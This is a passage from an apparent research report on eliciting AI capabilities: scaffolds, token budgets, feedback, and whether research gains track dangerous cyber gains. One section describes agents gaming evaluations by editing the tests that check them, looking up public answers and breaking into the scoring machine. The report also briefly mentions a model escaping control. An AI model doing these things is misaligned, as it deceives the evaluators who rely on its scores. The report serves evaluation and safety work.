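A scaffold can also change the question a model receives. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. These tests measure behaviour, but the same problem could affect capability tests. One scaffold, map-reduce, split each question among several copies of the model and usually dropped the multiple-choice options. Average scores fell by 7.3 points with map-reduce and changed by less than a point with the other two scaffolds. Asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods.

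The averages hid large differences between models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A gain measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about the gain on another, even with the same scaffold and questions.

Looking up gains in the academic literature is an unreliable substitute for measuring them, because papers typically test models well behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those that could be ranked, the typical paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

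Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that did give it, the gap was only 3.52 points. The headline figure may be too high, or researchers who record their test dates may be more careful. For anyone measuring elicitation, it is more worrying that only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so their audit can't show how many conclusions would change with a stronger model or better elicitation.

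### How a measured gain goes wrong

The most common mistake is tuning on the test tasks. A team that rewrites its prompt after seeing which tasks failed partly fits the prompt to those tasks, so the gain will shrink on new ones. Test tasks can also leak through a benchmark's own materials. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* relays a report that one of the official scaffolds for the customer-service benchmark loads worked examples that overlap with the benchmark's test set. METR excluded tasks that its team had already used in development. An inflated gain on dangerous tasks makes a developer too cautious, while an inflated gain on research tasks may lead it to think it has entered the band when it hasn't.

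Picking the best of several scaffolds creates the same bias, because the top score is often partly due to luck. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another avoids this.

A tester who tries only a bad scaffold will underestimate the model. METR found that two popular agent scaffolds of the time, ReAct and AutoGPT, did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model. In Starace's study, Haiku scored 46% on the easier questions with ReAct but only 23% with planner–executor.

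The gain from a scaffold also depends on the skill of its builder. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models improved GPT-5.4-mini far more than the scaffolds it wrote for itself. A small gain may therefore reflect the builder's limits, and the same model could improve later with a better builder's scaffold.

Testing several scaffolds helps, particularly if the tester keeps the results for each task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. For the danger threshold, a task is within the model's reach if the model solves it with at least one scaffold, so the total from the best single scaffold is too low. The tester should still rerun the solved tasks, because more attempts also make a lucky success more likely.

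Cheating is harder to catch because it looks like success. An agent that can run code may edit the tests that check its work, and one with web access may look up the answers, such as GAIA's public validation answers. A model without tools can do neither, so part of the apparent gain from a tool can come from cheating. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, it checked for one form of cheating and saw no sign that the model had tried to break out of its closed environment.

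Testers can check for cheating by reading the records of successful runs, starting with tasks that only the enhanced agent solved. On research tasks, a cheat counts as a failure because a faked experiment is useless to an alignment team. On dangerous tasks, testers should remove the cheat from the score but record how the agent did it. An agent that fails to break into the target server but breaks into the machine that scores its work has still shown some ability to break into computers.

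## Measuring capability across inference budgets

A model's score also depends on how much it can compute before the tester stops it. Testers usually limit the tokens, steps, time or money each attempt can use. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was close to an answer. If an attacker, a research team or the model itself could use more than the tester allowed, any resulting improvement in performance is part of the elicitation gap.

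### The success curve

A success curve shows the share of attempts that succeed within a given budget. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. GPT-6 Astra solved one of them, problem 74, in all six of its attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists the costs of the six solutions as $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. The curve for this problem is therefore at 2 out of 6 for a budget of $100, 4 out of 6 for $200 and 6 out of 6 for $300. A tester who limited each attempt to $40 would have reported that Astra could not solve the problem.

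To draw the curve for a whole benchmark, let s be the final score of a run (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and κ the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. For a budget of t tokens:

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. One set of long runs is enough to cover every smaller budget, because the tester can check which runs had already succeeded within that budget. The results for smaller budgets are only approximate if the agent can see its remaining budget, since it might have worked differently under a tighter limit.

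A single score can mislead even when the tester reports the budget. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, GPT-5.4 scored 57.8% with a low reasoning budget, 61.5% with a medium one and 60.2% with a high one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3%, 34.2% and 55.9%. The gap between the two models was 25.5 points at the low setting and 4.3 at the high one. A tester who stopped at the medium setting would have concluded that extra reasoning barely helped Gemini and missed the 22-point gain at the high setting.

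The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the same problem in its cybersecurity tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

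*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks using the same simple ReAct scaffold. The models were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The team added earlier AISI results from two cyber benchmarks. One tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string by breaking into a system or solving a security puzzle. The other, The Last Ones, tested five models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

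The team made three changes to normal practice. It raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, or up to 100 million on the cyber benchmarks. It used context compaction, much as the richer ARC-AGI-3 set-up does, to condense the running text once it passed 130,000 tokens. On the five main benchmarks, it let a model submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run if it judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent.

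Each model did ten runs of each task in the main experiment. In five runs, it learned after each answer whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench (a medical benchmark with partial credit), how many points it had earned. In the other five, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations typically use and the study's limit. The ± figures are spreads across models. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

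| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | about 12 |
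| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so some models gained far more than others. FrontierMath is the weakest evidence because there were only 12 tasks and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

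McFadyen and colleagues say that both software benchmarks have little headroom beyond typical budgets. That is fair for SWE-Bench Pro, though its tiny gain depends on starting from a large budget. It is too strong for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37% and the score was climbing almost as fast as FrontierMath's. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%.

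A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no feedback. The curves therefore measure whether a right answer appeared, which is easier than identifying it. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the no-feedback scores on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. The last-answer score is the better one for an alignment team that can't check the answers itself.

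### Testing whether a curve has flattened

McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising by comparing it at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (y(limit) − y(limit / 2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the percentage score, and g is the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The team considers a curve to have plateaued if g is below 1.

SWE-Bench Pro gives an approximate worked example, because 16 million tokens is close to half of 30 million. The average score rose by 0.27 points, and log₁₀(30/16) is 0.273, so g is about 0.99, almost exactly on the line. Individual models fall on both sides of it with no clear pattern.

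The cut-off between a plateau and a rising curve is also sensitive to noise. A model's curve on SWE-Bench Pro in one feedback condition comes from 500 runs, so growth of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget amounts to 1.5 more successes in the last doubling. A curve with one success in that doubling therefore counts as a plateau, while a curve with two counts as rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success adds 5.5 points per tenfold increase. Testers should therefore publish g with a bootstrap interval instead of labelling the curve as a plateau or rising.

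On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. Two late successes would have been enough to classify any one model as still rising, but it is unlikely that all ten met that standard by luck. All six models' scores were also still rising on TerminalBench, while on HealthBench all six had flattened before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while newer models generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score flattened apparently because it could get no further, and the much stronger Mythos Preview's because it had already completed most of the steps.

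A plateau can also come from the test's rules. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended with tokens left because the model kept repeating an answer. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have produced better results, so the plateau describes the model in the scaffold tested.

An agent that runs out of tokens won't necessarily do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly hit its token limit but gained almost nothing on the cyber benchmark Cybench from a much larger simulated budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested this directly by repeating 21 runs that had hit a limit of 5 million tokens and letting them continue past it. Some improved substantially, while others still produced poor solutions.

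The evidence closest to alignment work comes from *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which studied agents that try to improve other models through post-training. Extra tokens helped on the easier benchmarks. On the hardest, a mathematics competition, about 14 million more tokens led to one more solved problem, which is within the noise. The agents used the extra compute to refine their initial strategy. If alignment research often needs a better strategy, the gains from more tokens alone may level off early.

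### Reach, efficiency and reliability

An average score can rise because a model solves new tasks, needs fewer tokens for tasks it could already solve, or fails at those tasks less often. McFadyen and colleagues measure these causes separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs on those tasks, and reliability is the share of its runs that succeed on them.

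On the capture-the-flag tasks, reach rose by about 49 percentage points at average difficulty from the oldest model to the newest, and reliability rose by about 22. The newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens per solved task as the oldest. That comparison partly mixes easy tasks with harder ones that only newer models solve, but on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest still used only about 40% as many tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, reach rose by only 3.5 points and reliability by 10. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five and efficiency on four.

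Reach and reliability matter differently at the thresholds for usefulness and danger. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only reach, but a research team also needs reliability because someone has to find and discard the failed work.

A small token budget especially understates how hard a task a model can complete, because harder tasks take more tokens. Across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person eight times as long needs roughly four to eight times the tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

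The token budget affects time horizons, which measure capability as the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. One recent model's 80% horizon on the cyber tasks was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about four hours at 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities at 2.5 million tokens will underestimate both how capable its models are and how quickly they are approaching the threshold.

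### One long run or many short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can give them to one run or divide them among ten. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches by counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it. Dividing the study's full budget this way raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench.

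The first two benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer from scratch with little compute. Coding and mathematical work needs longer runs for an attempt to have much chance of success, so on SWE-Bench Pro ten short runs beat one long run only when the total budget exceeds about 23 million tokens. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

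The advantage of a long run may not last, however. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points, because the best solution is ten times as likely to come from the larger group. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets every system gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Beyond some point, a tester may learn more by starting new runs than by extending one.

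Repeated attempts find more solutions because runs differ. In an older test reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. Someone still has to recognise which answers are right. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, using the answer key to pick the best of three runs added 4.5 points. Combining the three runs without the key changed the score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method.

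Telling a model during a run whether its answers are correct can also affect its measured capability. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The effect of feedback was not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. A test with feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, or for a mathematician with proof-checking software. Such a test overstates what a model can do on open-ended research questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

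### The budgets in FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark shows how much capability a test with a fixed budget can miss. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures he considered difficult and interesting. An AI must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check the proof. In the official test, each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models Epoch tested solved none.

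Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 conjectures and cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) excludes these results from the benchmark score because the budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts varied.

All the solutions to the three extra conjectures cost more than $300. Two of four attempts solved Problem 1, for $405 and $1,384. One of three attempts solved Problem 548, for $363, and one of three solved Problem 571, for $617. A single attempt with a larger budget could therefore easily have missed them too. Epoch also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. Because the extra spending paid for both longer runs and more runs, these results don't show how much either would raise the score alone.

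The official result also involved a metering error. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices, and attempts that ran to the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch later corrected the costs and excluded the $405 solution to problem 1. However, when Astra's true spending reached $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, and Astra might have solved more or fewer problems had the tool been accurate. Under a dollar budget, a price cut can also raise a model's score without any change to the model.

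Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions came from other efforts, so they can't show what Astra would have done with more money. But they show that failure at $300 in August was weak evidence about what would be out of reach two months later.

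### What to report

A tester should publish the whole curve with its interval, compare models over the same range of budgets, and state the limits on tokens and submissions. McFadyen and colleagues found that, of 61 published sources for these benchmarks, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not state how many answers a model could submit. A reader also needs to know whether the model received feedback, whether any correct answer counted, how the tester divided the budget between runs, and why unsolved runs ended.

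The range of budgets tested should extend well beyond what the tester expects to need, because the resulting curve ends at the longest runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished runs of security agents to calculate results at lower budgets, and found that budget had almost no effect for DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench. That model had run under a low limit, so the flat result is weak evidence about whether a larger budget would help.

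Long runs need not be expensive. AISI paid about $10 on average for a cyber run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that a single 100-million-token run costs $3,000 to $5,000, but it assumes that every token costs $30 or $50 per million. Much of a long agent run is usually text that the model rereads, which costs far less, and many runs finish before the limit. The larger expense is repeating the runs across many tasks.

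If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do in that set-up, but the curve doesn't show how far the rise will continue. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If that pattern held, a model that scored 50% with 50 million tokens and gained 10 points per tenfold increase might reach 60% with 500 million. Its score might also flatten before then, or jump as Gemini's did. The developer should assume that a dangerous capability keeps rising until a longer test shows otherwise, but for research it should count only the performance it has already measured at a budget it can afford.

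## Testing whether research usefulness and dangerous capability rise together

Whether better elicitation widens or narrows the band depends on r/a, the developer's research gain divided by the largest dangerous gain. There are reasonable arguments that the two gains grow in proportion, that the research gain grows faster, and that the dangerous gain grows faster.

### The case that they rise together

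The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer gives one version of the argument in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), a response to critics who expect automated alignment research to be sloppy in ways that people can't detect. Clymer accepts that agents will have to generalise from work that is easy to grade to work that is hard to grade. If they don't, he argues, they will be like students who can finish a one-month project but couldn't spend ten years on a Nobel-worthy discovery, and they won't yet be catastrophically dangerous either.

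The expectation that research usefulness and dangerous capability rise together rests on the premise that causing a catastrophe, like doing research, takes long, complex work that nobody has graded. An agent running a research project and an agent breaking into a defended network both have to plan, notice their own mistakes, abandon dead ends and keep going for days. Elicitation that improves these general skills should therefore help with both tasks.

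Clymer's argument is about levels of ability, so it bears more directly on D and U than on the gains from elicitation. It also sets a high bar for usefulness, because he asks when people could defer to AI researchers. One commenter on his post said that AIs able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but with no interesting ideas of their own, might speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times. Another objected that such tasks would have to make up more than 90% of the work. If agents instantly do a share p of the work, the whole project goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. A 5x speed-up therefore requires agents to do 80% of the work and a 10x speed-up requires 90%, and more if people spend time explaining tasks or checking results.

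### The case that danger gains more

An agent that attacks a computer can usually tell whether the attack worked, so with more compute it can make more attempts and discard the failures. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calls fields like this highly verifiable. Machines can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world. Knowing whether an attempt worked also helps in fine-tuning and at run time, where correctness feedback raised scores on some of AISI's benchmarks.

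Alignment research often has no such signal. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment argues that this is true even of experimental alignment research, because somebody has to judge whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to measure. Training an AI mainly on experimental results would then fail to teach it to make that judgment.

The speed-up formula gives another reason the two might not rise together. Suppose engineering takes up 60% of an alignment team's time. Agents that do all of it instantly make the team 2.5 times as fast, and after that a better engineering scaffold adds nothing. An attacker whose whole operation is checkable has no such limit, so the dangerous gain could keep growing after the research gain had stopped.

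This argument fits hacking best. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to wait for laboratory results, and a model trying to escape human control may get only one attempt, so in both cases the feedback could be as poor as it is in alignment research.

### The case that research gains more

Elicitation takes expert time, good feedback and a lot of compute, and an AI developer has more of all three than most attackers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Few attackers other than states could sustain that spending.

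Developers can also create a success signal for some alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents public benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy. The agents had to propose training methods and data that would improve several of these scores at once without much loss of general ability. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the problem they targeted. This approach is limited to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

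A developer's resources help alignment research only if the developer spends them on it, and Carlsmith lists a shortage of compute, money and staff among the serious ways that automated alignment research could fail. OpenAI reports that its documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. This is evidence of more effort, but more staff time doesn't necessarily produce a larger research gain.

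### How to run a paired test

A direct test would apply a series of enhancements to one model and measure its research ability and its dangerous abilities at every step. The model's refusals and filters should be off, because a restriction on either kind of task would look like a difference in gains between research and dangerous abilities.

The tester starts with a simple scaffold and a budget of, say, 1 million tokens per attempt, then raises the budget to 10 million and then 100 million. After that, the tester adds retained reasoning, then a planning scaffold, then fine-tuning on general agent tasks. The tester applies each step to both suites. Finally, the tester adds enhancements aimed at one suite, such as hacking tools or a library of alignment experiments, spending equal staff time on each suite and reporting these results separately.

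The tasks in both suites should take skilled people between an hour and a week, so that neither score sits near 0% or 100%. Each suite should also include some tasks that a program can check and others that only an expert can judge. In the research suite, a checkable task might be to improve a safety benchmark, and an expert-judged task might be to answer an unsolved research question. In the cyber suite, the checkable task might be to break into a test server, and the expert-judged task might be to plan an attack on an unfamiliar organisation without confirmation that any step would work. This division lets the tester separate the effect of a task's subject from the effect of its feedback. Scores on all four groups of tasks should rise together if general agency causes the gains, whereas the checkable tasks should gain more in both suites if feedback causes them.

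The tester should compare compute-equivalent gains, because raw scores can point the wrong way. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points on the research suite and 20 on the cyber suite, and a new scaffold adds 9 points on research and 12 on cyber. The cyber score rose more, but the compute-equivalent gains are

r = 10^(9/12) ≈ 5.6 and a = 10^(12/20) ≈ 4.0

Research therefore gained more, and the band became about 1.4 times as wide. Over a series of steps, the tester can plot log a against log r. A slope of 1 means the gains are proportional, above 1 the band is narrowing, and below 1 it is widening.

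Outside testers rarely know how much compute went into a model. They could instead run several unenhanced models on both suites and rank them by a common measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They could then express each gain as the number of index points an unenhanced model would need to add to match the enhanced score.

The ratio r/a is noisier than either gain. If the tester knows each gain to within a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the ratio is known only to within a factor of about 2.7. A measured ratio of 1 could then be anything from about 0.4 to 2.7, so a band calculated to be 10x wide could actually be anywhere from 4x to 27x wide. The test needs enough tasks to narrow that range, and it needs repeating on other models because the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another.

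### The closest existing experiment

None of the studies described so far is a paired test of this kind. McFadyen and colleagues came closest, since they ran four of their models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) on both the capture-the-flag tasks and the main benchmarks. As token budgets grew, cyber scores kept rising while SWE-Bench Pro scores almost levelled off.

This is only weak evidence that dangerous capability gains more, because in the cyber runs the model always learned whether it had succeeded, while in half of the software runs it didn't. The team collected the cyber data separately and left it out of its own analysis of feedback for this reason. Scores on TerminalBench, a harmless benchmark, also kept rising, so the SWE-Bench Pro result may reflect that benchmark rather than a general difference between useful and dangerous work. None of the benchmarks tested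 alignment research.

### Agents on open-ended research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work much closer to that of an alignment team. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when data in tables has shifted away from what a model has seen.

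Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks without engineering help. Eleven of the team's collaborators had made predictions beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

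Both papers were clear rejections. On a six-point scale, the persona paper got 2 and the other got 1. The agents began with hypotheses that the human authors thought sensible, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, although it had about 110 hours left.

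The finding most relevant to proportionality is that extra resources changed little. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When the team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold, its changes didn't fix the main problems. A rerun of the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold used up its $3,000 in just over two days and repeated nearly all the same failures.

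Reasoning effort did help. Earlier trial runs with reasoning switched off produced thinner literature reviews and much worse writing, though the team also revised the scaffold between the trial and final runs. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect that more reasoning would improve results further, but that more time or money would not.

This result is weak evidence because it comes from only two questions and five runs. Everything failed on the grading scale, so it couldn't show small gains, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team have publicly argued that runaway AI self-improvement isn't imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues contrast the result with an earlier test in which a similar set-up built and released an iPhone app. Elicitation seems to help a lot with engineering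 and much less with deciding what to investigate, which supports the view that open-ended research gains less from elicitation than checkable work does.

The result doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is below the usefulness threshold, because an agent that does all the engineering but can't choose a good research direction could still speed up a team whose members choose well.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

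In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for a lot of help. When OpenAI's own researchers used agents in their everyday work over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

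According to the November report, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These averages cover kinds of work with widely different completion rates. The figures below come from the report and from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about it.

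| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Building evaluation environments ranks near the bottom, and it is probably the item closest to alignment research, since much of that research consists of designing tests for models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports success rates for broader categories from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

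These figures can't isolate the effect of elicitation. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Both the models and the budgets also changed between March and October. Median daily spending rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. To find out how much of the rise came from higher spending, OpenAI would have to rerun a fixed set of tasks with one model at several budgets.

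People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every core idea they named for either that model or GPT-6 Astra. If that pattern is general, AI helps alignment research less than it helps research on making models more capable, and a developer shouldn't use the gain in capabilities research to estimate the gain in alignment research.

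### Cyber progress against research progress

Cyber ability has risen quickly over the same period. In spring 2026, a version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Naam, by contrast, found in September that OpenAI's research agents had hardly improved. He estimated that they succeeded unaided 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, and that their July results were close to the average for January to July.

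OpenAI's report had described success rates over those months as generally rising. Both accounts could be right, because agents can improve on long tasks without much change in the task length at which they reach 80%. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard on real requests. If one request in ten is impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

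The November figures no longer support the idea that research ability is flat. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), now puts the 80% length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He now says OpenAI's figure grew from June to October, though far more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks implied.

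There is also evidence that AI already contributes a lot to some research. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The estimate is about capabilities research and relies on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't see. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. Still, the estimate suggests that unaided success on single tasks is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory.

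The larger problem is that a capture-the-flag task in a cyber benchmark has a definite answer, while a researcher's everyday request may be half-formed. Naam estimates that the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol should complete 80% of the time in benchmark conditions are about 16 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage in practice. Real attacks on defended networks are surely messier than capture-the-flag tasks too. If that shortens the cyber tasks models can complete by a similar factor, most of cyber's apparent lead over research disappears.

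It is fairer to compare benchmarks with each other. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the gain in reach from the oldest to the newest models was about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 25 on TerminalBench, compared with 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and very little on SWE-Bench Pro. Models improved more at mathematics, which is harmless, than at hacking, although FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. Newer models seem to improve most on tasks where a program can check the answer and older models left room for improvement, and whether the task is dangerous seems to matter less.

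### Elicitation gains and differences between models

Most of this evidence compares one model with its successor, so it mixes changes in base capability with changes in elicitation. If cyber scores rise faster than research scores as base capability grows, models will become dangerous sooner than a straight extrapolation from research scores would suggest, and the estimate of D/U should fall. That would not be evidence about r/a. A developer can wait for its next training run before acting on a lower D/U, but a fall in r/a can put a model it has already deployed outside the band.

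Outsiders find it hard to tell gains from elicitation apart from gains from pretraining, because post-training counts as elicitation and companies seldom disclose whether successive releases share the same pretraining. If Mowshowitz is right that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, many comparisons between its models are partly comparisons of elicitation.

A developer can separate the effect of a new model from that of a new scaffold by testing the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds. Suppose last year's model scores 20% on a cyber suite in last year's scaffold and 30% in this year's, while the new model scores 40% and 60%. The best score would rise from 20% to 60% in a year. The new model adds 20 points in the old scaffold, and the new scaffold then adds another 20, twice what it adds to the old model. The developer can run the same four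 combinations on a research suite and convert both sets of scores into compute-equivalent gains to see whether the new scaffold helps research as much. The comparison would also show whether the scaffold's advantage grows with the model on only one suite. If it does, the gap measured today between the useful and dangerous thresholds would be wrong for the next model.

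## Choosing whose effort sets the danger threshold

The danger threshold is D/a, where a is the largest gain that anyone with access to the model can get on dangerous tasks. Before a developer can estimate a, it has to decide which people to count. A company that counts only its customers will place the threshold higher than a company that also counts spies, even if both run the same tests on the same model.

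### The candidate actors

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The list comes from a review of threat analysis on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves out access to the model, presumably because the taxonomy is for models with openly released weights, which everyone can download. With a closed model, potential attackers differ more in their access than in anything else.

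The entries below are rough judgements. All but the last row assume a model that a company sells but keeps on its own servers.

| Actor | Access | Money | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
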